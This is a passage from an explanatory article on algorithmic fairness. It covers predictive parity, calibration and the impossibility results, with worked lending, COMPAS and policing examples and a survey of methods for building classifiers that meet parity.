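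Bell and colleagues conclude that fair models are "abundant rather than rare". Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because the program chose people using their true outcomes. The experiment showed that a suitable selection existed, but not that a classifier could make it using only the information available beforehand. Bell and colleagues leave finding such a classifier to later work.

Some of the successes also depend heavily on measuring gaps in percentage points. In the diabetes data, the base rates were 90 per cent for women and 45 per cent for men, and suitable selections existed only when the program selected between 5 and 10 per cent of people. When it selects 5 per cent, the overall true positive rate is about 6 per cent and the false positive rate about 4 per cent. One group's true positive rate could then be several times the other's, and the gap would still be within a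 five-point limit.

The study also leaves out the NPV. In the example with PPVs of 0.76 and 0.72, the NPVs are 0.74 and 0.86, a gap of 12 percentage points. A classifier can therefore come close to both predictive parity and equalised odds but still be far from overall predictive parity. Anyone who relies on the negative label should add the NPV to the calculation.

Considering more groups makes the task harder. Bell and colleagues show that base rates differ at least as much between groups defined by race and sex together as between groups defined by either attribute alone. The differences are usually larger, which leaves fewer possible combinations.

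### When people respond to the classifier

So far, the base rates have been fixed. But people may behave differently if they know a classifier will judge them, for instance by paying taxes they might otherwise have evaded. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) shows with a mathematical model that an institution can use this response to meet both standards.

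In their method, the institution first adjusts the classifier, partly by randomising some decisions, until the true and false positive rates are equal across groups. It then changes the stakes of each decision, such as the size of a fine or benefit, until the groups behave alike. Once the groups' base rates are equal, their PPVs and NPVs are equal too.

The drawback is that the same decision may have different consequences for different groups. Suppose that 80 per cent of one group but only 60 per cent of another would comply with a rule to avoid a £100 fine. The institution could raise the fine for the second group until 80 per cent of its members complied, but people from the two groups would then pay different amounts for breaking the same rule. Penn and Patty compare such differences with means-tested benefits and income-based fines. The comparison is weaker for a fine that depends on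 race or sex, because income directly affects how much a fine hurts.

Penn and Patty also find a broad set of circumstances in which an institution can meet both standards without unequal stakes, though this isn't possible in general. The approach requires people to change the outcome itself. If they only learn how to get a better result from the classifier, for example by rewording a job application, the base rates stay the same and the conflict remains. Incentives also can't do much about outcomes that people don't choose, such as many diseases.

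### Why a longer checklist doesn't settle the matter

Another response to the conflict is to check more criteria. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that no finite list of criteria can rule out every disparity if the groups' data differ.

Their theorem covers criteria that compare the average of some quantity between two groups. Equal selection rates are an example, because a selection rate is the average of a quantity that is 1 for people the classifier selects and 0 for everyone else. The proof represents the whole difference between the groups' data as an arrow in a space with very many dimensions. Each criterion checks one direction in that space, and a classifier passes if the arrow has no component in that direction. If the classifier passes every check but the groups still differ, the arrow must point in an unchecked direction. The classifier would fail a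 criterion that checked that direction, even if the base rates were equal.

Predictive parity doesn't fit this form directly, because the PPV is a ratio of two averages, the share of a group who are true positives divided by the share with a positive label. But if both averages are equal between groups, the PPVs are equal too. A finite list of ordinary criteria can therefore guarantee predictive parity by including these two equalities.

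The theorem is less damaging to fairness checks than it may sound. It counts any difference in the data as a disparity, even one that doesn't affect how anyone is treated, so the failed criterion may not matter. Matsui Smola and Smola also show that, under certain assumptions about the data, the largest disparity that can remain shrinks as the list of criteria grows, provided the list includes the most informative ones.

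They then consider infinite lists that check every property of a score, and recover older impossibility results, including a theorem by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan about calibrated scores. If base rates differ, only a score that distinguishes the two classes perfectly can satisfy both equalised odds and sufficiency. A classifier with two labels is a score with two values, so this result also covers overall predictive parity for two classes. It doesn't contradict the three-class exceptions, because it assumes a two-class outcome.

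## Testing for conflict with calibration

When a score is calibrated within groups, 70 per cent of the people in each group who score 0.7 have the outcome. Decisions based on such a score still often fail to meet predictive parity. The impossibility theorem that writers tend to cite on this subject concerns a different conflict, between calibration and equal average scores across groups for people with the same outcome.

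### The theorem about scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered any rule that gives people scores between 0 and 1. They asked when it can meet three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** in each group, a share s of the people with score s belong to the positive class.
- **Balance for the positive class:** the average score of people who belong to the class is the same in each group.
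- **Balance for the negative class:** the average score of people who don't belong to it is the same in each group.

The balance conditions extend equalised odds to scores. If scores could only be 0 or 1, the two averages would be the true and false positive rates.

Kleinberg and his co-authors proved that all three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the rule predicts perfectly. The proof takes five steps:

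1. Take a group of N people with base rate p. If 100 of them have a score of 0.3, calibration means that 30 of the 100 belong to the class, and their scores also add up to 30. Adding up over all the scores, the group's total score equals its number of class members, pN.
2. Let y be the average score of members and x the average score of non-members. The total score is then pNy + (1 − p)Nx. Setting this equal to pN and dividing by N gives py + (1 − p)x = p.
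3. If y is less than 1, this rearranges to x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p).
4. The balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups, so p/(1 − p) must be the same too, and the base rates are equal.
5. If y is 1, x must be 0. Every member then has a score of 1 and every non-member a score of 0, which is perfect prediction.

A small example confirms the result. Suppose a score has only two values, 0.8 and 0.2, and each group has 100 people.

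| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a score of 0.8 | 50, of whom 40 are members | 25, of whom 20 are members |
| People with a score of 0.2 | 50, of whom 10 are members | 75, of whom 15 are members |
| Base rate | 50% | 35% |
| Average score of members | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Average score of non-members | 0.32 | 0.25 |

The score is calibrated in both groups but fails both balance conditions. Better predictions for group B wouldn't solve the problem. If they raised the average score of group B's positive class to 0.68, the average for its negative class would be 0.17 by the equation in step 3, even further from group A's 0.32.

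Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. For example, if members of the positive class had an average score of 0.95 in both groups, non-members would average 0.05 in one group and 0.03 in the other. The gap is small, but few real scores are that accurate.

The theorem does not imply a conflict between calibration and predictive parity. In the example, if everyone with a score of 0.8 gets the positive label, the PPV and NPV are both 0.80 in each group. The score is calibrated and its labels meet overall predictive parity, although balance fails. If each label's outcome rate is used as its score, the theorem gives the familiar conflict between overall predictive parity and equalised odds.

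### How a threshold can break parity

Calibration and predictive parity can conflict when a threshold gives the same label to people with different scores. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose calibrated score for the chance of repayment is at least 0.5. In each group, 100 applicants qualify, each with a score of 0.6 or 0.9.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved with a score of 0.6 | 50, of whom 30 repay | 80, of whom 48 repay |
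| Approved with a score of 0.9 | 50, of whom 45 repay | 20, of whom 18 repay |
| PPV | 75/100 = 0.75 | 66/100 = 0.66 |

Each score is equally reliable for both groups, but approval is less reliable for group B, whose PPV is 0.88 times group A's. This is because the PPV is an average over everyone approved, and approved applicants in group B more often have the lower score.

Carnegie Mellon University's *Algorithmic Fairness (Lecture 15)* (2021) derives the general formula. For a calibrated score S with threshold t, the PPV in group a is:

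PPV = Σ s × P(S = s | S ≥ t, G = a), summed over all scores s from t upwards

Under calibration, a score s means the same in every group, and a group's PPV is the average score of its members who receive the positive label. This average can differ between groups because the share of positively labeled people with each score can differ. The NPV is one minus the average score of everyone else in the group, so overall predictive parity can fail on either side of the threshold.

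The lecture notes conclude that calibration "almost" implies equal PPVs, because it does imply them if the scores above the threshold have the same distribution in each group. "Almost" overstates the connection. A calibrated score's average in a group equals the group's base rate, so groups with different base rates can't have the same overall score distribution. Their distributions above the threshold could still match, but there is usually no reason to expect this.

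Chouldechova also warned in 2017 that well-calibrated scores can fail predictive parity at a given threshold because the groups' score distributions may differ. A two-valued score, such as the one with 0.8 and 0.2, is an exception because everyone above the threshold has the same score. Likewise, if the lender raised its threshold to 0.7, only applicants with a score of 0.9 would qualify, and the PPV would be 0.90 in both groups.

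Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, measured the effect using FICO scores, which American lenders use to judge creditworthiness. They treated the scores as calibrated for both white and Black people and applied the most accurate decision rule. The PPV for predictions of repayment was 0.91 for white people and 0.79 for Black people. The NPV was lower for white people, at 0.80 compared with 0.87 for Black people.

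Equal PPVs don't prove that a score is calibrated, either. If 70 per cent of group B's applicants with a score of 0.6 repaid, and 95 per cent of those with 0.9, group B's PPV would be 0.75, the same as group A's. But both scores would understate group B's repayment rates.

### The average and the borderline case

The lender in the example held both groups to the same standard, since any applicant with a score of 0.6 or more got a loan. The groups' PPVs can still differ because PPV counts applicants far above the threshold as well as borderline ones. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. It limits the outcome test, which treats unequal PPVs as a sign of unequal standards.

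Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, give an example involving police searches. Suppose white drivers have either a 1 per cent or a 75 per cent chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers either a 1 per cent or a 50 per cent chance. Officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10 per cent. Their searches succeed 75 per cent of the time for white drivers and 50 per cent for Black drivers. Under the outcome test, officers would appear to search Black drivers on weaker evidence, although they apply the same threshold to everyone.

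The gap can even suggest that the wrong group is disadvantaged. In another of their examples, police search 71 per cent of red drivers and 64 per cent of blue drivers, and find contraband in 39 and 44 per cent of those searches. These figures could arise because officers search red drivers when the chance of guilt is at least 30 per cent but blue drivers only when it is at least 35 per cent, which disadvantages the red group. But the same figures could arise with a threshold of 30 per cent for red drivers and 25 per cent for blue drivers, if the evidence separates guilty from innocent blue drivers more clearly. Most of the blue drivers searched would then be well above the threshold, so the high success rate would hide how low that threshold is.

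Simoiu and colleagues therefore built a "threshold test", a statistical model that estimates each group's threshold and risk distribution together. They applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest police departments in North Carolina and found that infra-marginality can make the outcome test misleading in practice. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) calls the threshold test a significant step forward but notes that it requires considerable statistical knowledge.

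A computer program is easier to assess than an officer's suspicions, because the assessor can look up its scores and threshold and compare outcomes among people at or near that threshold. *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Rate Parity* (2022) describes a statistical test for this comparison, including a version for cases where nobody knows the outcomes of people below the threshold. If people with the same score have the same outcome rate in each group, and one threshold applies to everyone, any gap in PPV comes from differences in how the groups' scores are distributed.

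Closing such a gap can mean treating similar people differently. To raise group B's PPV from 0.66 to 0.75, the lender could refuse 60 of the 80 applicants in group B with a score of 0.6. That would leave 20 approved applicants with each score, the same mix as in group A. But the lender would refuse three-quarters of group B's applicants with a score of 0.6 while approving everyone in group A with that score. Comparing only the two PPVs would not reveal this difference, because they would be equal.

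Calibration also fails to rule out some forms of discrimination. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, illustrate this with redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans by neighbourhood. Suppose half the applicants in a district have a 95 per cent chance of repaying and the other half have a 45 per cent chance. A bank that looked only at addresses would give them all a score of 0.70. The score would be calibrated if that estimate was right for each demographic group. But a bank that required 0.75 would refuse the whole district, including the applicants with a 95 per cent chance of repaying. If most of the district's residents belonged to a minority, the bank could exclude creditworthy members of that minority without violating calibration.

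### The evidence on COMPAS

COMPAS scores aren't probabilities, so they can't be calibrated in the strict sense. Researchers have instead tested whether people with the same score reoffend equally often in each group. If a score passes this test, an assessor can make it strictly calibrated by replacing each value with its observed rate of reoffending. The test doesn't require higher scores to mean higher risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that a score equal to one minus the true risk would pass.

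In September 2016, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, replied to ProPublica using a subset of its data with 5,278 Black and white defendants. They calculated these rates:

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested, low risk | 29% | 35% |
| Rearrested, medium risk | 53% | 56% |
| Rearrested, high risk | 73% | 75% |
| PPV if medium counts as a positive prediction | 0.59 | 0.65 |
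| PPV if only high counts | 0.73 | 0.75 |

Flores and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that predicted rearrest from age, sex and race, and found that the odds of rearrest were 1.45 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. When they added the COMPAS score to the model, this ratio fell to 1.09 and was no longer statistically significant. The relationship between score and rearrest also did not differ significantly by race. They concluded that a given score means roughly the same likelihood of reoffending for both races.

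Chouldechova tested calibration more directly by plotting the share of Black and white defendants who reoffended at each of the ten COMPAS scores. The plot, based on 6,150 defendants, showed that COMPAS was approximately well calibrated by race.

These results support only approximate calibration. In Flores and colleagues' counts, the six-point gap in the low-risk category is too large to be due to chance, though the category spans four scores and Black defendants may have had more of the higher ones. Their model also adjusted for age and sex, whereas calibration compares everyone with the same score. The gap was wider for violent offences, with 38 per cent of white and 47 per cent of Black high-risk defendants rearrested. The corresponding odds ratio for race was 1.24, which was not statistically significant, but that doesn't establish that the rates are equal.

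Merging the medium and high categories also affects the PPV comparison, because 46 per cent of the Black defendants in the merged category had the high label, compared with 32 per cent of the white ones. If Black defendants had been rearrested at the white rate within each original category, their PPV would still have been 0.62, compared with 0.59 for white defendants. The different mix of labels therefore accounts for about half of the PPV gap of 5.5 percentage points. The rest comes from differences in rearrest rates within the categories, which may partly reflect a different mix of individual scores.

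The same score means different things for men and women, so the PPV gap between them isn't just a result of averaging. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that less than half of women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60 per cent of men. Across the scale, women reoffended about as often as men who scored about two points lower. Similarly, Chouldechova reports that early studies found a risk assessment used by the US federal courts to be calibrated by race but not by sex.

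### Getting decisions from calibrated scores

In *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions*, Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2019) showed how much of predictive parity a decision-maker can recover from a calibrated score with rules that use only a person's score and group.

No method works for every calibrated score. Suppose a score gives all the members of a group that group's base rate, such as 0.5 for everyone in group A and 0.35 for everyone in group B. It is calibrated, but the people selected from each group will have a PPV equal to the base rate, however the decision-maker selects them. To exclude such cases, Canetti and his co-authors assume that the same score values occur in every group. Their results then depend on what kind of rule the decision-maker may use:

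| Rule | What it can equalise |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | PPV, but for some scores only by selecting nobody below the very highest score |
| A separate threshold for each group | PPV or NPV, but not always both |
| Two thresholds for each group, with no decision between them | PPV and NPV |
| Selective abstention until the groups' remaining scores match | PPV, NPV and both error rates, among the people who get a decision |

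With separate thresholds, the decision-maker can choose any common PPV between the highest base rate and the highest score. To reach that PPV exactly, the decision-maker may have to choose randomly among people at the threshold, as the lender does among applicants who score 0.6.

Canetti and colleagues warn that the result of equalizing PPVs may be "unsatisfying from a social justice standpoint". A group with fewer high credit scores would need a stricter threshold to reach the same PPV, even if it was already disadvantaged. On COMPAS data, where a high score counts against a defendant, equal PPVs required a stricter rule for Black defendants than for white ones.

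Abstaining means passing the case to someone else, such as a judge. In the loan example, the lender could send 60 of group B's 80 applicants with a score of 0.6 to a loan officer instead of refusing them. The PPV among automatic approvals would again be 0.75 in both groups. Canetti and colleagues made PPVs and NPVs approximately equal on the COMPAS data by setting two thresholds for each race, and abstained in fewer than 20 per cent of cases.

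Equalising the error rates as well required more abstentions. The rule had to abstain in about 25 per cent of all cases if it abstained only for white defendants or equally often for both races, and in about 36 per cent if it abstained only for Black defendants. Some of these cases may have fairly decisive scores, because the rule abstains to match the groups' distributions, not to set aside the hardest cases.

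Abstaining leaves the groups with equal base rates among the people who still get an automatic decision, so it doesn't overturn the impossibility results. Somebody must still decide the other cases, and Canetti and colleagues acknowledge that the whole process can't equalise all four measures when the original base rates differ.

Abstaining isn't always necessary if PPV and NPV are the only targets. Benger and Ligett showed that randomised rules can equalise both whenever the groups share an attainable pair of values. On the FICO data, the best such rule reduced accuracy from 88.2 to 86.8 per cent.

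### Calibration for many classes

With more than two classes, a score is a list of probabilities. A hospital program might give a patient 0.1 for routine, 0.6 for urgent and 0.3 for emergency, and then choose the label with the highest probability. Calibration within groups can mean several things for such a list:

- **Full calibration:** among patients with the same list, the share in each class matches the list.
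- **Class-by-class calibration:** among patients with 0.4 for routine, 40 per cent are routine cases, whatever their other two probabilities, and likewise for every class and value.
- **Label calibration:** among patients labelled urgent with a probability of 0.6, 60 per cent are urgent cases, and likewise for every label and value.

Full calibration implies the other two. It also implies sufficiency for the score, which Benger and Ligett define for any number of classes.

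Even full calibration doesn't guarantee equal PPVs. Under full or label calibration, the PPV of "urgent" is the average probability of being urgent among patients with that label. If half of those patients in group A have a probability of 0.6 and half have 0.9, while in group B 80% have 0.6 and 20% have 0.9, the PPVs are 0.75 for A and 0.66 for B, as in the lender example.

Class-by-class calibration is weaker still, because it can leave PPVs unequal even if both groups have identical scores. Suppose each row below describes 100 patients in each group, with probabilities and true shares in the order routine, urgent, emergency.

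| Probabilities | Label | True shares in A | True shares in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | Routine | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 |
| 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 | Emergency | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | Emergency | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 |

In group A, 200 patients have a predicted probability of 0.4 for routine, and 80 of them (40 per cent) are routine cases. The other probabilities also match the observed rates, so the score is calibrated class by class in both groups. But only patients in the first row are labelled "routine", and that label is correct for 50 per cent of them in group A and 40 per cent in group B.

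If calibration holds for labels and everyone with a given label has the same predicted probability for it, PPVs are equal between groups for every class. This is the many-class counterpart of a score with two values. If full calibration holds and everyone with a given label has the same complete list of predicted probabilities, the labels also satisfy sufficiency.

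## Building a classifier that meets predictive parity

Applying a threshold to a calibrated score usually produces labels that fail predictive parity, so a builder who wants parity has to change how scores are converted to labels. Giving each group its own threshold can equalise the PPVs. Equalising the NPVs as well usually requires making some decisions at random. Both methods use each person's group to make decisions, which the law may forbid.

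### A separate threshold for each group

Raising a group's threshold normally raises its PPV, because it excludes the selected people who are least likely to belong to the positive class. A builder can therefore adjust the groups' thresholds until their PPVs match. *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity* (Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng, 2022) shows when this is the best way to equalise PPVs and turns the method into an algorithm called FairBayes-DPP.

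"Best" here means the lowest total weighted error. The builder picks a number c between 0 and 1, and each false positive has weight c while each false negative has weight 1 − c. Without a fairness requirement, the best rule gives the positive label to everyone whose probability of belonging to the positive class is above c.

Separate thresholds are optimal if this unconstrained rule's lowest PPV in any group is at least as high as the highest base rate of any group. This condition matters because a threshold can't push a group's PPV below its base rate, which is its PPV when everyone in it gets the positive label. In ProPublica's COMPAS counts, the lowest PPV is 59 per cent and the highest base rate is 51 per cent, so COMPAS would meet the condition. A rule always meets it if no group's base rate is above c, which is likely when false positives are expensive, as in lending.

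FairBayes-DPP needs past cases with known outcomes and groups. It has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary model to estimate each person's probability of belonging to the positive class.
2. Run the check. If it fails, Zeng and his co-authors recommend considering another fairness criterion.
3. Try many thresholds for one group, and for each of them find the threshold in every other group that gives the closest PPV.
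4. Keep the combination with the lowest cost of errors.

The model doesn't need retraining, so the fairness steps are quick. Zeng and colleagues measured disparity by adding up each group's distance from the overall PPV. In simulations with base rates of 20 and 60 per cent, the algorithm cut the disparity from 0.113 to 0.038, and accuracy fell from 78.1 to 77.8 per cent. Much of the remaining 0.038 is probably noise, because the unconstrained model had a measured disparity of 0.046 even when both base rates were 20 per cent and the true disparity was zero.

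On the Adult and COMPAS datasets, the algorithm also reduced disparity with almost no loss of accuracy. A larger test used more than 200,000 photographs of faces and a model that predicted attributes such as hairstyle for men and women. For "bangs", the disparity fell from 0.069 to 0.007 and accuracy stayed at 95.9 per cent. For "big lips", it fell from 0.115 to 0.023, but accuracy dropped from 71.7 to 70.6 per cent. One of the 27 attributes, "young", failed the check.

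The proof of optimality assumes that the builder knows everyone's true probability, whereas a trained model only estimates it. The algorithm also does not constrain the NPVs.

### When the best rule refuses the safest applicants

If the check fails, the most profitable rule with equal PPVs may select the people in a group who are below a cut-off and reject those above it. *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Baumann, Hannák and Heitz, 2022) showed that this happens when the target PPV is below the group's base rate.

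In lending, for example, fixing the PPV also fixes the average profit per loan, so a lender that profits at that PPV wants to make as many loans as possible. It has to lower the average chance of repayment among the group's borrowers to the target while refusing as few people as possible, so it would refuse the safest applicants first, because that lowers the average fastest.

Suppose a lender gains £7 from each repaid loan and loses £3 on each default, so it profits on average from lending to anyone with more than a 30 per cent chance of repaying.

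| Group | Applicants | Chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 0.60 |
| A | 500 | 0.20 |
| B | 40 | 0.50 |
| B | 40 | 0.70 |
| B | 20 | 0.95 |

Without a fairness requirement, the lender approves the better half of group A, with a PPV of 0.60, and all of group B, with a PPV of 0.67. Group A's PPV can't go higher, because none of its applicants has more than a 60 per cent chance of repaying, so group B's must come down. The cheapest way to do this is to refuse the 20 applicants in group B with a 95 per cent chance of repaying, which leaves 80 borrowers with a PPV of exactly 0.60. This changes nothing for group A, but 19 of the 20 people refused would have repaid, and the lender's expected profit falls from £1,870 to £1,740.

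Baumann and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with the same gains and losses. One group had 20,000 members and a base rate of 39 per cent, and the other had 2,000 members and a base rate of 60 per cent. The best rule with equal PPVs approved members of the larger group with a chance of repayment above 0.37, and members of the smaller group with a chance *below* 0.84. When the groups were the same size, the best rule used ordinary thresholds of 0.44 and 0.08. The rule for the smaller group reversed because changing the decisions for a large group costs the lender more than rejecting the best customers in a small one.

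Ordinary thresholds can also have harsh results. Baumann and his co-authors trained a model on ProPublica's data and considered a court that regards releasing someone who reoffends as ten times as bad as detaining someone who would not have reoffended.

| | White defendants | Non-white defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold without a fairness requirement | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| PPV | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| False omission rate | 0.11 | 0.11 |
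| Threshold with equal PPVs | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| PPV | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| False omission rate | 0.18 | 0.03 |

To equalise the PPVs, the court would detain almost every non-white defendant and far fewer white ones. This would also create a 15-percentage-point gap between the false omission rates, which had been equal. Building a classifier with overall predictive parity therefore requires equalising the PPVs and the false omission rates together.

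### Matching both labels from calibrated scores

Benger and Ligett solved this problem for two classes. Their "predictive parity" is overall predictive parity, since it requires equal PPVs and equal false omission rates. Their method needs calibrated scores with a finite number of values, the share of each group that has each score, and the relative sizes of the groups, but not the data behind the scores. If the scores are perfectly calibrated, the resulting rule meets the standard exactly and has the lowest possible loss from errors among rules that use only score and group.

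It starts with one group at a time. Let π be the group's base rate, p its PPV, q its false omission rate and μ the share of the group that receives the positive label. The base rate is a weighted average of the other two rates:

π = μp + (1 − μ)q

For an informative classifier, p is above the base rate and q is below it. The method then determines which pairs of p and q are attainable for the group.

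For any given μ, a **randomised threshold** gives the highest possible PPV and the lowest possible false omission rate. The builder gives the positive label to people with the highest score, then the next highest, and so on until a share μ of the group has it. If only some of the people with the last score are needed, a lottery chooses among them. For example, if 20 per cent of a group have a score of 0.9, the next 25 per cent have a score of 0.6, and 30 per cent must receive the label, then everyone with 0.9 gets it and so do two-fifths of those with 0.6.

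The builder can reach less informative pairs of PPV and false omission rate by ignoring some scores. A **mixed rule** applies the randomised threshold to a randomly chosen share η of the group and gives everyone else the positive label with probability μ, whatever their score. The PPV becomes ηp + (1 − η)π and the false omission rate ηq + (1 − η)π. As η falls, both rates move towards the base rate π.

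On a graph of p and q, each group's attainable pairs form a region that extends from the point (π, π) to the curve that the randomised thresholds trace. A classifier meets overall predictive parity when both groups have the same pair, so that pair must lie where their regions overlap.

The pair with the lowest loss is always on the edge of the overlap. The algorithm finds the lowest loss on each piece of this edge by solving a quadratic equation, then keeps the best result. The chosen pair usually lies on the edge of one group's region but inside the other's. The first group can then have a randomised threshold, while the second needs a rule that sometimes selects people with lower scores over people with higher ones. Baumann and colleagues similarly concluded that, for continuous scores, the optimal rule is unfair within every group but one.

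### An overlap worked by hand

When each group has only two scores, the regions are rectangles, so they are easy to find. Suppose a lender has 200 applicants in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Higher score | 0.7, for 100 people | 0.9, for 90 people |
| Lower score | 0.3, for 100 people | 0.1, for 110 people |
| Base rate | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Attainable PPVs | above 0.50, up to 0.70 | above 0.46, up to 0.90 |
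| Attainable false omission rates | from 0.30 to just under 0.50 | from 0.10 to just under 0.46 |

In the overlap, the PPV is above 0.50 and at most 0.70, and the false omission rate is at least 0.30 and below 0.46. The most accurate choice is a PPV of 0.70 and a false omission rate of 0.30. Group A reaches it with a plain threshold that approves the 100 people with a score of 0.7.

For group B, the base-rate equation gives μ = (0.46 − 0.30)/(0.70 − 0.30) = 0.40, or 80 approvals. If all 80 went to people with a score of 0.9, the PPV would be 0.90, which is too high. The lender must approve 60 people with a score of 0.9 and 20 with a score of 0.1. Of these, 54 + 2 = 56 repay, so the PPV is 56/80 = 0.70. The 120 refused applicants include 30 with a score of 0.9 and 90 with a score of 0.1. Of these, 27 + 9 = 36 would have repaid, which is 36/120 = 0.30 of those refused.

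The lender now meets overall predictive parity, but its accuracy in group B has fallen from 90 to 70 per cent, and its decisions in group A haven't changed. It refuses 30 people who are very likely to repay and lends to 20 who are very likely to default, only because it can't predict group A's repayments as well.

### What parity cost on real data

The losses were much smaller in Benger and Ligett's three case studies.

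| Data | Groups | Accuracy without parity | Most accurate rule with parity | Rule with parity closest to equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO credit scores | White and Black | 88.2% | 86.8% | 86.6% |
| COMPAS | White and Black | 66.3% | 65.6% | 65.3% |
| Income in California | Men and women | 81.9% | 81.7% | Not reported |

For COMPAS, Benger and Ligett assumed calibration within groups by giving each score the same reoffending rate for both races. In their more realistic income study, they trained a model, calibrated it separately for men and women, and tested the rule on new people, repeating the process 100 times. The average gap in PPV fell from 3.6 to 0.5 percentage points, and the gap in false omission rates from 3.3 to 0.4. Small gaps remain because the calibration is imperfect. Benger and Ligett prove that neither gap can exceed twice the largest calibration error.

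Overall accuracy doesn't show who is worse off under parity. In the FICO study, the PPV for Black applicants rose from 0.79 to 0.91 and the false omission rate from 0.13 to 0.23. For white applicants, the PPV stayed at about 0.91 and the false omission rate rose from 0.20 to 0.23. The base rates didn't change, so the base-rate equation implies that the lender approves a smaller share of both groups. A larger share of the people it refuses would have repaid. On COMPAS, the most accurate rule that meets parity labels every Black defendant with a score of 5 or more as high risk, a lower cut-off than the unconstrained rule uses.

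The algorithm can also find the rule with parity that comes closest to equalised odds. Benger and Ligett measure the distance by averaging the differences between each group's true and false positive rates and the overall rates. The smallest distance was 0.070 on FICO and 0.146 on COMPAS. Their formula and published figures imply that the most accurate rules were already at about 0.071 and 0.150, so choosing the closest rule reduced accuracy only slightly but also barely reduced the distance.

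Adding groups makes the problem harder, because one pair must lie in every group's region, and with many groups there may be no such pair. Benger and Ligett suggest that builders might then minimize the differences in PPV and false omission rate instead of aiming for exact equality.

### More than two classes

Methods for more than two classes mostly leave out predictive parity, partly because of how the PPV is calculated. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025), which covers two classes, distinguishes linear criteria from linear fractional ones. Selection rates and error rates are linear because each is a count of predictions divided by a number that the classifier can't change, such as the size of the group. The PPV is linear fractional because changing the classifier can change both the number of correct positive predictions and the total number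 of positive predictions.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, derived the most accurate fair classifier for any number of classes, and gave one method for use during training and another for afterwards. Their theory covers equal selection rates, equal true positive rates, two versions of equalised odds, and equal accuracy, all of which are linear constraints. It doesn't cover predictive parity, which isn't linear. A builder could make it linear by fixing a target PPV for each label and then searching over the targets, much as Baumann and colleagues do for two classes. Zhang and colleagues don't attempt this, and some sets of targets would be impossible to reach.

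Vadlamani and colleagues address predictive parity for a classifier that may return several classes at once. Their method builds on conformal prediction, which lists enough classes for each person that the list contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent. Predictive parity then means that, among people whose list includes a given class, the same share of each group actually belongs to that class. Making a prediction doesn't require knowing the person's group.

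Its guarantee for predictive parity is weak. Vadlamani and his co-authors prove that some setting keeps the gap within a chosen limit, provided the limit is at least as large as the difference between the groups' class distributions. The proof uses the setting that lists every class for everyone, so a doctor would learn nothing from the lists. If 50 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another are routine patients, and every patient's list includes "routine", the gap is ten percentage points, the same as the difference in base rates.

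For smaller limits, they control the proxy that subtracts each group's base rate from its PPV. Listing every class also brings the proxy gap to zero, but they didn't do that in their experiment. They predicted six levels of education for nine racial groups and set a limit of 0.10. The largest proxy gap fell to about 0.09, from between 0.27 and 0.41 depending on how they scored the classes. The average list grew from about three classes to between 3.1 and 3.3.

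### Meeting the number without improving decisions

A builder can close a gap in PPVs by making decisions worse. Suppose a lender has 200 applicants in each group and approves everyone with a calibrated score above 0.5. In group A, 100 applicants have a score of 0.9 and 100 have a score of 0.3. In group B, 50 have a score of 0.9, 50 have 0.7 and 100 have 0.3. The PPV is 0.90 for group A and 0.80 for group B.

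The lender could raise group B's threshold to 0.8 and refuse the 50 people with a score of 0.7. Alternatively, it could keep group B's threshold unchanged and use a lottery to approve 20 of the people in group A with a score of 0.3.

| | A at first | B at first | B with a higher threshold | A with the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPV | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| NPV | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
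| Share approved | 50% | 50% | 25% | 60% |
| True positive rate | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 75% | 65% | 76% |

The higher threshold equalises the PPVs but helps no applicant. It denies loans to 50 more people in group B, 35 of whom would have repaid. The harm shows up in the lower NPV, the halved approval rate and the lower true positive rate.

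The lottery is harder to detect because it achieves full overall predictive parity, with a PPV of 0.80 and an NPV of 0.70 in both groups. Group B gains nothing, and 14 of the 20 lottery winners default. Group A's false positive rate has more than doubled and its accuracy has fallen, although the increases in its approval rate and true positive rate may look like progress.

An assessor therefore needs each group's figures from before and after the adjustment. Approval rates at each score are also useful, because they would show that the lender approves a fifth of group A's applicants with a score of 0.3 but none of group B's, or that it refuses people in one group while approving others in the same group with lower scores.

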